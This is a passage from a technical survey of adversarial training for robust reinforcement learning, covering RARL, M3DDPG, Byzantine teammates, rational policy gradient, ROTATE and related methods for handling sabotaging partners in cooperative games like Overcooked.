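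But this calculation needs the full payoffs, and it assumes that both robots use the same τ and play the resulting equilibrium. The adversary is there because the partner might do something else, so the level that works best between two copies of the same agent may not be the best with an unfamiliar partner.

Data on how partners behave are more useful, and are easier to use with hard limits. If all actions are 1 apart, r is a probability, and a designer can compare it with how often people depart from what the agent expects. The designer can also work backwards from the point where the policy changes. For the stag hunter, the designer needs to decide only whether the 90% estimate could be wrong by more than 40 percentage points, and for the car, only whether r belongs between 0.11 and 0.65. The same is possible with an entropic penalty, but few people could judge whether a risk aversion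 of 1.10 is plausible without first converting it to probabilities.

Limiting distance alone also doesn't account for the partner's interests, so both kinds of adversary may still switch the partner to hare even when that leaves the partner worse off. Other researchers limit the adversary to behaviour that would make sense for a real partner.

In large games, the designer usually can't calculate at which level of caution the policy changes, so they have to train agents at several levels and test them with partners left out of training, as Gonzales and colleagues did. In their tests, the most cautious agents lost a lot of reward in the stag hunt, while moderately cautious agents lost almost none in Overcooked. A level that suits one game may therefore not suit another.

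## Adding a trained adversary to a task that is not a contest

A robot learning to walk has no opponent, and neither does a team of robots with a shared reward. A designer can add one by training a second learner whose reward is the negative of theirs, which turns the task into a zero-sum Markov game. Unlike the imagined opponents of the previous section, which were terms in a formula, this adversary is usually a neural network that learns by trial and error how to lower the robots' reward. The designer limits it by choosing what it controls and how much force it can apply.

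### Pushing a simulated robot

A policy that walks well in a simulator may fall over on a real floor, because no simulator gets mass and friction exactly right. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) treated such errors as extra forces. Higher friction, for example, acts like a force on the feet opposing the robot's movement. A robot that can withstand well-chosen forces should therefore cope with many differences between the simulator and the real world.

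Their adversary pushes on chosen points of the body, such as the foot of a one-legged hopper. It sees the same state as the agent, acts at the same time and has a fixed maximum force. If μ is the agent's policy and ν the adversary's, training looks for

max over μ of min over ν of E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T ]

where r₁ to r_T are the agent's rewards over an episode of T steps.

Minimax-Q would have to solve a payoff table for every state, which is impractical when positions and forces vary continuously. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) instead alternates between two ordinary learning problems. The agent learns for a while against a fixed adversary, then the adversary learns against the fixed agent.

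Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies for each task, with and without an adversary. The table gives the average reward of the best policy of each kind when nothing disturbs it:

| Task | Trained without adversary | Trained with adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Half-cheetah | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Walker | 5,418 | 5,854 |

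Training with an adversary therefore lowered scores little, if at all, in normal conditions, and raised two of them by 7–8%. The advantage was clearer when the robot's mass or friction differed from its training value, and when a new adversary learned to disturb the finished policy. The attacks also made physical sense. When the pendulum's cart was moving fast with its pole upright, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so that the pole would fall unless the cart sped up further.

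The idea predates deep learning. In 2005, Jun Morimoto and Kenji Doya described "robust reinforcement learning", in which an actor, a disturber and a critic learn together. They took the game between actor and disturber from H∞ control, a branch of engineering that designs controllers as if an adversary chose the disturbances. An H∞ controller keeps its total cost below a fixed multiple of the total squared disturbance, whatever form the disturbance takes. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) returns to this measure, training on the ratio of accumulated cost to accumulated squared disturbance.

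In *Adversary A3C for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Gu, Jia and Choset (2019) built the game in hardware, using a pendulum with two motors on the same axis, one for the agent and one for the adversary. Both learn from the same batch of experience instead of taking turns, which halves the number of episodes they need.

### Treating every other agent as hostile

In a task with several agents, the other agents can play the adversary, so the designer doesn't have to invent a force. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2019) takes this approach with an algorithm called M3DDPG.

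M3DDPG extends an earlier algorithm, MADDPG, which gives each agent i a critic Qᵢ(s, a₁, …, a_N). During training, the critic uses every agent's action to estimate agent i's future reward. MADDPG evaluates the critic at the actions the other agents would normally take, and M3DDPG replaces these with the actions that would hurt agent i most.

Finding those actions exactly would take a long search at every update, so M3DDPG takes a single step in the direction that lowers the critic's estimate fastest:

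εⱼ = −α ∂Qᵢ/∂aⱼ, for every other agent j

Agent i then learns from the target

y = rᵢ + γ Qᵢ(s′, a₁′ + ε₁, …, aᵢ′, …, a_N′ + ε_N)

where the primes mark the next state and the next actions. Suppose another agent's next action is 0.5, and Qᵢ rises by 2 for each unit that this action increases. With α = 0.1, the step is −0.2, so the imagined action is 0.3 and agent i's estimate falls by about 0.4. With α = 0, the algorithm is ordinary MADDPG. A fixed α made training very unstable, because the slopes change so much as the critic learns. Li and colleagues therefore set the length of the step directly, sometimes in proportion to the size of the action.

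The tests of M3DDPG used four small games that mix cooperation and rivalry. In one, three slow predators chase a faster prey. In another, two agents try to reach one of two landmarks without letting a rival work out which one is the target. In every game, the team's score was highest when an M3DDPG team faced a MADDPG rival, and lowest when a MADDPG team faced an M3DDPG rival.

For a harder test, they froze each team and trained a new rival from scratch solely to lower that team's reward. The M3DDPG teams kept more of their reward in all four games. This is better evidence of robustness than the direct matches, which a policy could win just by being more skilful.

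But one small step finds only the worst action close to what the others already do. It can nudge a rival off course but can't make it head for the other landmark. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their agents may still do badly against opponents with drastically different strategies. *ROMAX* (Sun, Kim and How, 2021) replaces the step with a convex relaxation, a simplified version of the critic whose minimum is easy to compute and never higher than the true minimum. This gives a guaranteed lower bound on the critic's estimate, though the estimate itself can be wrong.

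### When only one teammate may be hostile

M3DDPG prepares each agent for harm from all the other agents at once. In a team of ten robots, one breakdown or hack is far more likely than nine at the same time. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, assume that at most one agent turns hostile in each episode. In engineering, a "Byzantine" failure is one in which a component may do anything, including the worst thing possible.

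Before each episode, chance gives every agent i a hidden *type* θᵢ, which is 0 if the agent is cooperative and 1 if it is hostile. An adversary replaces the hostile agent's actions with its own. The teammates don't know who it is, but they can form a belief from the history H of what they have seen. Each agent looks for the policy π that achieves

max over π of E over p(θ | H) of [ min over adversaries of V_θ ]

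where V_θ is the team's expected future reward when the types are θ. Earlier methods in effect used the fixed starting probabilities p(θ) here, so the agents were as wary of a proven ally as of a likely traitor.

In the stag hunt, an agent can choose better by updating its belief about whether its partner is hostile. Suppose a partner has a 25% chance of being hostile, and a hostile partner always leaves the agent to hunt alone. Hunting stag is then worth 3 on average, compared with 2 for hare. Before the hunt, the agent sees whether the partner sets off towards the stag, which a cooperative partner does 90% of the time and a hostile one 50%. If the partner sets off towards the stag, Bayes' rule lowers the chance that it is hostile to 16%. If it doesn't, the chance rises to 62.5% and stag is worth only 1.5, so the agent switches to hare. An agent that kept to the original 25% would hunt stag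 either way.

In large games, a neural network estimates the belief after training on episodes in which the designers know who was hostile. Li, Guo and colleagues prove that, as time goes to infinity, an agent that updates its belief does at least as well against the worst adversary as one with a fixed belief. The proof relies on the belief converging to the truth. But real episodes are finite, and a traitor who behaves normally until the decisive moment reveals little before then.

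The experiments included a foraging task, in which four agents collect three pieces of food on a 12-by-12 grid, and a StarCraft II battle of four marines against three. If one of the four marines is hostile, the other three face it as well as the three enemies. The researchers trained new adversaries to take over each agent in turn. In both tasks, the belief-based team earned close to the maximum possible reward under attack, and did as well as a team that knew the true types. Without an attack, it earned as much as a standard algorithm. Across a wider range of attacks, its average reward was higher than the baselines' by 5.9% in foraging and 25.5% in StarCraft.

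M3DDPG was one of those baselines, but it uses a different algorithm, so a version of the new method without the belief network is a fairer comparison. In one battle, the team trained without the network treated the traitor's advance as help. Two wounded marines retreated, and the enemy killed a third that they had left exposed. The team with the belief network concentrated its fire on one enemy at a time and moved its healthiest marine forward to protect the others.

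### Whom to attack, and how often

M3DDPG slightly changes every other agent's action at every step, while the Byzantine adversary completely controls one agent for a whole episode. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang et al., 2026) varies both the number of agents under attack and how often they are attacked.

Each episode begins with the team randomly split into two groups. The attack then hides each group from the other by zeroing the parts of each agent's observation that carry the most information about the other group. With some probability, it also replaces the smaller group's actions with ones as unrelated as possible to what the larger group is doing. It measures how related they are by *mutual information*, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In a battle between two groups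 of marines, the attack made its victims retreat while their teammates fought.

This adversary tries to break up coordination and lowers the reward only as a result, so it is not strictly zero-sum. Adversaries that directly minimise the reward depend on the critic's estimates for bad actions, and those estimates can be unreliable. In these battles, such adversaries often just moved back and forth.

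Teams trained against other attacks often resisted the attacks they had trained on but lost many more battles under this one. The new method also helped when there was no attack but a teammate was missing. With one of eight marines disabled, the team trained with it won 88.4% of its battles. The win rate was 78.1% when training corrupted the same observations with random noise instead of hiding them, and 38.5% when the noise was computed to mislead the agents.

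The best number of agents to attack depended on the team. For a team of five units in one battle, attacking at most one worked best, while the eight marines could learn with up to four under attack. Larger attacks generally made the team more robust, until the attacks became too severe to learn from.

### When the adversary is too strong

An adversary with enough force can stop any robot from walking. The agent's reward then stays near its minimum whatever it tries, so it learns almost nothing about which actions are better. Pinto and colleagues warned that very large forces make learning unstable for this reason.

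An adversary with modest force can also disrupt training by learning faster than the agent. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* (2022) points out that when a system is hard to stabilise, learning to upset it is easier than learning to control it.

The training reward alone can't show whether the adversary's strength is right. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, note that a high reward may mean the adversary is weak, while a low one may mean the adversary is strong or the agent is poor. So they chose their training settings by how well the agents did in separate conditions with different masses and friction.

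One remedy is to start with an incompetent adversary. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (Reddi, Tölle and colleagues, 2023) adds a bonus for randomness, weighted by τ, to the adversary's objective. The adversary then plays a quantal response, favouring harmful actions without always choosing the worst. Suppose one push would reduce the agent's reward by 2 and another would leave it unchanged. The adversary picks the harmful push 55% of the time when τ is 10, 88% of the time when τ is 1, and almost always when τ is 0.1. Training begins with a high τ and lowers it until the adversary is fully rational.

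This changes the adversary's skill but not its maximum force, so the agent still eventually faces the full worst case. In simulated walking and navigation tasks, the resulting policies scored higher and were more robust than those from RARL. Lee and colleagues use a similar curriculum for the frequency of attacks, raising the maximum probability of an attack on the team's actions whenever the team's average success rate is high enough.

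The designer can also use a general-sum game, in which the adversary's aims don't exactly oppose the agent's. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compared driving policies while a new adversary learned to disturb their steering and acceleration. The reward of a policy trained without an adversary fell rapidly, and the policy trained with RARL earned about as much. One policy trained in a general-sum game had no failures.

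### When taking turns makes the system unstable

An adversary of reasonable strength can still ruin training if the two sides update in the wrong way. Zhang, Hu and Başar showed this in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020), using systems simple enough to solve exactly. In their main example, the state is a single number x, which should be zero. Left alone, it grows to 2.7 times its size at each step. The agent pushes back with force kx and the adversary adds a push w:

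next x = 2.7x − 0.45kx − 0.15w

At each step, the agent's loss is x² + (kx)² − 2.07w². The last term penalises the adversary for pushing, and it reduces the agent's loss because the game is zero-sum. At equilibrium, k is about 5.5.

Starting training at k = 4.6 is unsafe, even though x shrinks to 63% of its size at each step when there is no adversary. A constant push of w holds x about 0.41w from zero. The agent then loses 3.64w² per step, while the adversary's penalty for pushing is only 2.07w². Since pushing twice as hard quadruples its net gain, the adversary has no best response. In the experiment, it kept learning to push harder until x grew without limit.

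Starting at k = 6.6 avoids this, because no pattern of pushes gains the adversary more than it is penalised for. The adversary's best response is w = 2.56x, and x still shrinks. But in the next phase, the agent learns against this fixed adversary, whose penalty is now 13.6x² per step, while the agent's own cost is (1 + k²)x². If the agent lowers k below about 3.5, the adversary's penalty exceeds the agent's cost, and the agent does better by keeping x away from zero. It therefore lowers k to about 2.9, where x stops shrinking and control is lost.

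Each side did what its objective rewarded. The mistake was to let the agent adapt fully to an adversary that would have changed its behaviour in reply. A warning sign would be a training cost that suddenly becomes implausibly low, here below zero, while x takes longer and longer to settle.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a different schedule works, in which the agent takes one small step, the adversary learns its best response from scratch, and the process repeats. If the agent's starting policy can already withstand the worst disturbance, every later policy can too, and the agent approaches the equilibrium. Li, Guo and colleagues use the same principle in their Byzantine method, where the adversary learns on a faster timescale than the team.

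The advice to start with a weak adversary can still apply, even though the adversary here is always fully trained, because the proof requires an agent that is already robust and an untrained neural network isn't. A curriculum could help the agent become robust before it meets a full-strength adversary. The proof also covers only linear systems with quadratic costs, and no comparable guarantee exists for the neural networks in most of these experiments.

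### Overfitting to one adversary

Even when training stabilizes, the agent may have learned to beat only the adversary it trained against. Vinitsky and colleagues give the example of a robot walking east in a side wind. If the adversary always blows from the north, the robot learns to lean north. It may fall over when the wind stops, and will do even worse in a wind from the south.

Adding random noise to the adversary's policy doesn't help, because gusts from both sides cancel out on average. The robot needs to prepare for a strong, steady wind from a direction it doesn't know in advance. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore train several adversaries from different random starts and pick one at random for each episode. If the robot learns to lean into one adversary's wind, another adversary can get more reward by blowing the other way.

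To check for overfitting, they paired agents with adversaries from other training runs, much as cross-play pairs agents with unfamiliar partners. Agents trained with one adversary earned high rewards against it but far lower rewards against the others. Agents trained with three did well against nearly all the adversaries.

The next table gives average rewards for three simulated robots when parts of their bodies had unfamiliar friction. The last column is for agents trained with random masses and friction instead of an adversary.

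| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Random conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Training against a population of adversaries helped the hopper a lot, the half-cheetah somewhat and the ant hardly at all. Training under random conditions helped the hopper and the ant even more but harmed the half-cheetah, which learned to do well on slippery ground at the expense of everything else. In these experiments, the adversary could only add to the agent's own actions. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that RARL did better with a single adversary because its designers had carefully chosen where on the body to push.

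The hopper's results improved as adversaries were added, up to three, and then began to decline, perhaps because the total amount of training stayed the same and each adversary got less practice. Averaging over a population also gives weak adversaries as much influence as strong ones. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) updates only the few most harmful adversaries. In its tests, when all the adversaries were updated, agents did poorly even against the most harmful one from their training.

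Czempin and Gleave (2022) found in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* that, in two simple zero-sum games, a new attacker needed longer to learn to beat an agent that had trained against more opponents. Training against more opponents therefore made an attack harder but didn't rule it out.

Another option is to reward a single adversary for varying its behaviour. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Adversary* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the adversary corrupts what the agents observe. It is trained both to lower the team's reward and to keep its behaviour random, so the team can't prepare for just one pattern of corruption.

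### Forgetting how to work in normal conditions

An agent that trains only under attack can forget how to act when there is no attack. Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, using a simulated wind farm of two turbines, one behind the other. Turning the front turbine slightly away from the wind moves its wake aside, so the turbine behind can produce more power. The adversary falsifies the controller's readings of wind speed, wind direction, turbine angle and power, each within a fixed limit.

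They compared three ways of training the two sides:

- In an arms race, each new controller trains only against the latest adversary, which trained against the previous controller.
- In "synthetic self-play", each new controller trains against all earlier adversaries and against ordinary sensor noise.
- In self-play, one controller and one adversary learn at the same time.

The best arms-race controller produced at least 7.9% more power than turbines that face the wind, even against the strongest adversaries in the final comparison. A controller trained with ordinary sensor noise lost 39% in its worst case.

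This is surprising, because training against only the latest opponent makes agents cycle through the same strategies in rock-paper-scissors. The arms race showed signs of the same problem. One controller did badly in clean conditions and another with ordinary noise, and later controllers had to relearn what earlier ones had already learned. The winner was about the seventh in a long series, and the researchers picked it because it had the best average performance against all the adversaries. An arms race can therefore produce a good controller, but the last one may not be the best.

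Synthetic self-play did best in clean conditions for most of training, as expected given its more varied opponents, but its performance there also fell near the end. The self-play adversary came to dominate its controller. Quick and colleagues warn that other random starts would almost certainly give different results, so the ranking of the three methods is weak evidence. The loss of normal performance is easier to check, by testing every saved policy without an adversary.

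The 39% loss also depended on which angles the learned controller was allowed to command. Under attack, it commanded angles so extreme that they would probably have broken a real turbine. A conventional controller with built-in limits dropped to roughly the power that turbines produce when they face the wind, and its design prevented it from doing worse. A simple limit on an agent's actions can therefore prevent some of the harm that adversarial training is meant to prevent.

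### Disturbances and other agents' choices

False sensor readings and pushes on a robot are disturbances. They may represent hacking or bad luck, but either way the set of possible disturbances doesn't depend on the agent's policy. Other agents, however, can respond to that policy. For example, a robot that withstands any push may still collide with a person who steps aside in a direction it didn't predict.

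The two kinds of robustness partly overlap. In the Byzantine experiments, a baseline trained against corrupted observations resisted them but failed when a teammate's actions turned hostile. The belief-based team, trained only against hostile actions, also did well when noise corrupted a teammate's observations. Li, Guo and colleagues explain that an agent with corrupted observations harms the team only through its actions. Training against harmful actions can therefore also protect against errors in a teammate's perception, but the reverse doesn't hold.

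Zhao, Trott and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents*, use the term *strategic robustness* for robustness to the way others respond. One agent, the principal, commits to a policy x₀, and the others then settle on some joint behaviour x. The principal looks for

max over x₀ of min over x in X(x₀) of u₀(x₀, x)

where u₀ is the principal's payoff. The set X(x₀) depends on the principal's policy, whereas the forces available to RARL's adversary don't depend on the agent's. It contains the approximate coarse correlated equilibria of the game that x₀ creates for the others, meaning joint behaviour in which nobody could gain much by switching to a fixed action. Widening the approximation covers people who make small mistakes or whose payoffs differ a little from the designer's estimates.

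Finding the worst such equilibrium is computationally hard in general. Zhao and colleagues prove that a fast approximation exists for a class called smooth games, which includes many models of traffic congestion. They also used the approach to set taxes in a simulated economy, and the resulting policy improved welfare by up to 15%, even with taxpayers that were not part of its training.

This adversary has to choose behaviour that the other agents would have some reason to adopt. The adversaries in M3DDPG and the Byzantine method are not restricted in this way, so they can make a teammate ruin a task even though the teammate would also benefit from its success.

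## Preventing sabotage in cooperative training

An adversary in a cooperative task can lower an agent's score just by refusing to help, whereas in soccer or poker it has to play well. In the Overcooked layout called forced coordination, one cook has to pass onions to the other. If the adversary keeps the onions, the team scores nothing whatever the agent does, and the agent learns as little as a robot pushed so hard that it can't walk. Limiting the adversary's force doesn't help in cooperative tasks, because the adversary can refuse to cooperate without using any force.

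Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, call this *self-sabotage*: the adversary harms its own interests in the underlying game to lower another's reward. It is hard to say exactly which behaviour counts. Cooks share one reward, so an adversary that lowers the agent's score always lowers its own, even when it exposes a real weakness. A partner who walks around the kitchen in an unexpected direction may reduce the number of soups the team makes as much as one who blocks the plates, but the agent can learn to work with the first and can do nothing about the second.

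### Requiring a possible partner

A small game from the same paper shows the problem. The agent chooses the row, the adversary chooses the column, and both receive the payoff shown.

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An adversary that minimises the agent's reward always plays E, which gives −1 whatever the agent does. All policies therefore have the same worst case, so all are security strategies. The agent may keep playing A every time, although this earns 0 with a partner who plays D.

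Lauffer and colleagues add one requirement, that the adversary's policy be a best response to at least one policy the agent might have. They call such an adversary *rational*. If π is the agent's actual policy and U is its expected reward, the adversary looks for

min over σ of U(π, σ), where σ is a best response to some policy π′

The policy π′ doesn't have to be the agent's own. C is a best response to an agent that plays A, and D to one that plays B. E is never a best response, because C and D both earn more than E against any row.

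If the agent plays A with probability p, it earns p against C and 1 − p against D. The lower of the two is highest at p = 1/2, so the agent settles on an even mix, which earns 0.5 with any rational partner. The adversary's responses now also help the agent improve. If the agent always plays A, the adversary plays D, and the agent learns that playing B more often would raise its reward.

The requirement changes nothing in a two-player zero-sum game, because whatever lowers the agent's reward raises the adversary's by the same amount. The most damaging policy against the agent is therefore already a best response to it. In rock-paper-scissors, training with and without the requirement produced very similar behaviour.

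### How rational policy gradient works

A game like Overcooked has far too many policies to check whether a given one is a best response to any of the others. *Rational policy gradient* avoids this check by never training the adversary to do harm. The adversary, called a *base agent*, learns only to maximise its own reward in a separate copy of the game. There it plays with a *manipulator*, which learns to lower the reward of the adversary's partner in the real game. The manipulator never plays in the real game, so it can affect that reward only by influencing what the adversary learns.

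Each update has five steps:

1. Copy the current policies of the base agents.
2. Let each copy play with its manipulator and take a small learning step towards higher reward. Repeat this N times.
3. Pair the updated copies with each other in the real game and measure the harmful objective, such as how little the first agent earned.
4. Change each manipulator in the direction that would have made the copies' learning serve that objective better.
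5. Discard the copies, and let each real base agent take one ordinary learning step with its manipulator.

With one lookahead step, θ for the base agents' parameters and φ for the manipulators', the update is

θ′ = θ + α₁ ∇_θ U(θ, φ)

φ ← φ + α₂ ∇_φ O(θ′)

θ ← θ + α₃ ∇_θ U(θ, φ)

where O is the harmful objective and the α's are learning rates. The manipulator's parameters affect O only through θ′, so its gradient has to pass through the base agent's learning step. Researchers call this kind of learning *opponent shaping*. An agent with no harmful objective needs no manipulator and simply trains with the adversary.

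Suppose the agent plays A in the small game. The manipulator can play B in the separate copy, where the adversary then learns to play D. In the real game, D earns nothing with A, so the agent learns to play B, and the manipulator switches to A. The manipulator can never teach the adversary to play E, since E earns −1 whatever the manipulator plays.

The players can keep countering each other like this indefinitely. With enough lookahead steps, however, the manipulator accounts for the agent's likely reply, and in Lauffer and colleagues' tests the agent then settled on the even mix. In rock-paper-scissors, this took more than eight lookahead steps.

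A manipulator could also do harm just by leaving the adversary badly prepared. The adversary trains with its manipulator but plays the real game with someone else, and a neural network can behave almost arbitrarily with a partner it has never trained with. To prevent this, *partner-play regularisation* makes the adversary spend a small part of its training with its real partners, again learning to earn more reward. A regularisation weight of 0.05 to 0.1 worked better for finding different ways of playing, and 0.1 to 0.2 worked better for making agents robust. If the weight is too large, the manipulator loses its influence and the adversary just learns to cooperate.

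### Different partners or saboteurs?

An agent can also become robust by training with a varied group of partners. *Adversarial diversity* creates such a group by rewarding policies that score well with copies of themselves and badly with each other. With two policies, each is trained to maximize its self-play score minus λ times its score with the other. "Cross-play" here means pairing different members of the group, even if they trained together.

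But the objective also rewards sabotage. Partners can learn a *handshake*, such as a particular first move, and stop cooperating with anyone who doesn't return it. They then do well with copies of themselves and badly with everyone else, without having learned a different way to do the task.

CoMeDi tries to prevent sabotage with *mixed play*, which *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani, 2025) describes. Actions come from either self-play or cross-play until a random moment, after which the policy plays with a copy of itself. The policy trains only on this second part, where it earns more by finishing the task. If it sabotages the task in a situation that usually occurs with strangers, it now also loses reward when playing with its copy.

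Lauffer and colleagues give a game where this isn't enough:

| | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 0.9 | 1 |

The two sensible pairs are A with C and B with F. Each scores 1 in self-play, and they score 0 when they swap partners. But A with D and B with E score 0.9 in self-play and −1 when they swap. Choosing these pairs instead changes the objective from 1 to 0.9 + λ, so sabotage is favoured whenever λ is above 0.1. The game has a single step, so CoMeDi has no earlier play to mix. Mixed play can still add weight to the self-play score, which raises the threshold for λ but doesn't remove it. The rationality requirement excludes D and E, because C always scores higher than D, and F always scores higher than E.

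Something similar happened in cramped room, a small Overcooked kitchen:

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| Adversarial diversity | 240 | 1.25 |
| Adversarial diversity with rational partners | 240 | 240 |

Under the two earlier methods, agents in cross-play stood in front of the plate dispenser so that nobody could finish a dish, which is why those methods scored low. All three methods were trying to find partners that don't work well together, so the rational version's score of 240 means it found none. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that this kitchen has very little real variety to find.

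The rational version did find varied policies in STORM, a grid game in which agents gather red and green coins and earn a reward when they meet with the same colour. One policy learned to gather red and the other green. When the two were paired, they detected the mismatch and switched in time to earn part of the reward, whereas CoMeDi's cross-play reward fell to zero. The researchers then added a square that reduced both agents' reward by 0.1 for each step either agent stood on it, and CoMeDi's policy learned to take large losses there in cross-play.

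Pairing agents from separate training runs gives better evidence of robustness. In forced coordination, self-play agents trained with two different amounts of randomness couldn't work together at all. When collecting onions, agents from the rational version could handle every way their partners passed them, while the others could handle only one. Agents from the rational version also scored much higher when paired across runs in two more complicated kitchens. Lauffer and colleagues describe their results in simplified versions of the card game Hanabi as comparable to or stronger than the baselines.

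### Attacking a finished policy

Researchers can use the same method to find weaknesses in an agent that has stopped learning. In cramped room, an ordinary adversary reduced a self-play agent's score to zero by blocking the plates, which would have stopped any cook. A rational adversary reduced the same agent's score from 240 to 4.6 by moving counterclockwise. The agent had learned that two cooks pass each other clockwise, so each waited for the other to move. Moving counterclockwise is sensible with a partner who does the same, so the attack exposed a habit that could also fail with an ordinary partner the agent had not met.

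The search was unreliable, though. In an earlier version of the paper, Lauffer and colleagues report that it found a weakness in only two of five runs, with scores of 4.6 and 15.1. A developer who ran it once could easily have concluded that the agent was robust.

The main comparison used a version of STORM in which agents can't see their partners' positions. PAIRED, one of the methods tested, trains an agent against whatever gives it the most regret. The table gives each agent's average reward at the end of training and against three attacks. The unrestricted attack may do anything, while the other two use rational adversaries. One minimises the agent's reward, and the other maximises its regret by looking for a partner with whom another agent does much better than it does.

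| Training method | End of training | Unrestricted attack | Rational attack | Regret attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Plain adversarial training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rational adversarial training | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Plain PAIRED | 0.13 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Rational PAIRED | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Plain adversarial diversity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rational adversarial diversity | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.25 |

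The agent from plain adversarial training scored 0 throughout. Its adversary had gathered no coins, so the agent never learned to do anything useful. The unrestricted attack works the same way, so it can't be used to compare agents.

Rational adversarial diversity, which did so well in Overcooked, was hardly better than self-play against the regret attack. In ordinary STORM, its agents adapted after seeing what their partners did, and hiding the partners' positions prevented this. That may explain the low score, but it also means the agents had not learned a policy that is safe without this information.

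The score of 0.96 against the rational attack is misleading, because the regret attack, which must also use a rational partner, reduced the same agent's score to 0.25. A perfect search for the lowest reward would therefore have found a score of 0.25 or less. Each figure in the last two columns is the result of a particular search, so the true worst case may be lower.

The method is also slow. Adversarial diversity took about twice as long as training without it, because it doubles the number of agents, and adding manipulators made training about three times slower again. Estimates of the manipulators' gradients vary a lot from sample to sample, so training needs large batches. The base agents always learn towards higher reward, but no theorem guarantees that they end up rational, and they may stop before they reach a best response to anything.

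### Partners chosen for regret

PAIRED, introduced in 2020, originally designed environments rather than partners. It trains an adversary to build levels and two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, to attempt each one. The adversary's reward is the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's, which estimates the protagonist's regret. An impossible level gives the adversary no reward because both agents fail.

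This idea removes sabotage from the first small game above. E gives both agents −1, so it produces no regret, while D earns the adversary 1 if the protagonist plays A and the antagonist plays B. In a longer game, however, a partner can learn to tell the two agents apart. It can then cooperate with the antagonist and sabotage the protagonist, which produces high regret but teaches the protagonist nothing. A level can't do this because its rules are the same for every agent.

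Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, study how to keep regret-driven partners competent. For a given partner, let B be the average score of the best possible teammate and G the score of the agent in training. The agent's regret is B − G. Suppose the partner maximises

B − G + λB

so that it also earns something for being a good partner to somebody. The partner that achieves the maximum must satisfy

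B ≥ (λR_max + R_min) / (λ + 1)

where R_max is the highest score any pair can reach and R_min is the lowest score any partner could give the agent.

The proof starts with the most competent partner possible, for whom B is R_max and G is at most R_max, so the objective is at least λR_max. The chosen partner must do at least as well, so (1 + λ)B − G ≥ λR_max. Since G is at least R_min, the bound follows. If scores range from 0 to 200, λ = 1 guarantees a partner with whom someone could score at least 100, and λ = 3 raises this to 150.

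But a partner can meet this bound and still sabotage the agent. Wang and colleagues describe a robot chef in a narrow kitchen that cooks well but shuts down for the rest of the episode if anyone comes too close. B is high because the robot's ideal teammate keeps away and never triggers the shutdown. An agent that doesn't know the rule soon comes too close, and the stopped robot then blocks the kitchen so that nobody could finish a dish.

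ROTATE therefore measures regret and competence from the situations the partner reaches, half of them with the agent and half with the ideal teammate. Once the robot has stopped, even the best teammate scores nothing, so shutting down produces no further regret and loses the reward for competence. A second theorem gives a similar lower bound for these situations.

The difference was tested in a game of up to five steps, in which two players could each choose heads, tails or sabotage at every step. Sabotage by either player ended the game with a payoff of −1. Partners that maximised regret only from the start of the game chose sabotage almost every time in over a third of the 341 possible situations, while ROTATE's partners almost never chose it.

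ROTATE trains a new partner in each round, adds it to a collection of earlier ones, and trains the agent with partners drawn evenly from the collection. It doesn't favour the partners with the highest regret, because some regret can't be removed. For example, if the agent and its partner must pick up different objects at the same moment, no policy suits both a partner who always takes the first object and one who always takes the second.

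Wang and colleagues tested ROTATE's agents on a foraging game and five Overcooked kitchens, with 9 to 13 unfamiliar partners in each. The agents had the highest average score in five of the six tasks. The exception was a kitchen where each cook can make soup alone, and training against an ordinary adversary that minimised the reward worked best there. The same method did worst in the foraging game and in forced coordination, where a team has to cooperate to score. This is fairly direct evidence that dependence on a partner makes zero-sum training fail.

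CoMeDi also did well in these tests, almost matching ROTATE in two kitchens, which is surprising after its results in cramped room. Lauffer and colleagues studied how CoMeDi's partners treat each other, while Wang and colleagues measured what an agent learns from training with them. A group that includes some saboteurs may still contain enough useful partners to learn from. CoMeDi's good scores in those two kitchens also came mainly from one type of test partner, trained with a standard algorithm.

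The best level of partner competence varied by task. In one kitchen, a moderate weight on competence produced the best agents, and agents learned less from very cooperative partners. In foraging, more competence was better. The theorems don't determine the best level, because they show only that the partners will be competent, not whether an agent learns more from competent partners.

### Partners from a generative model

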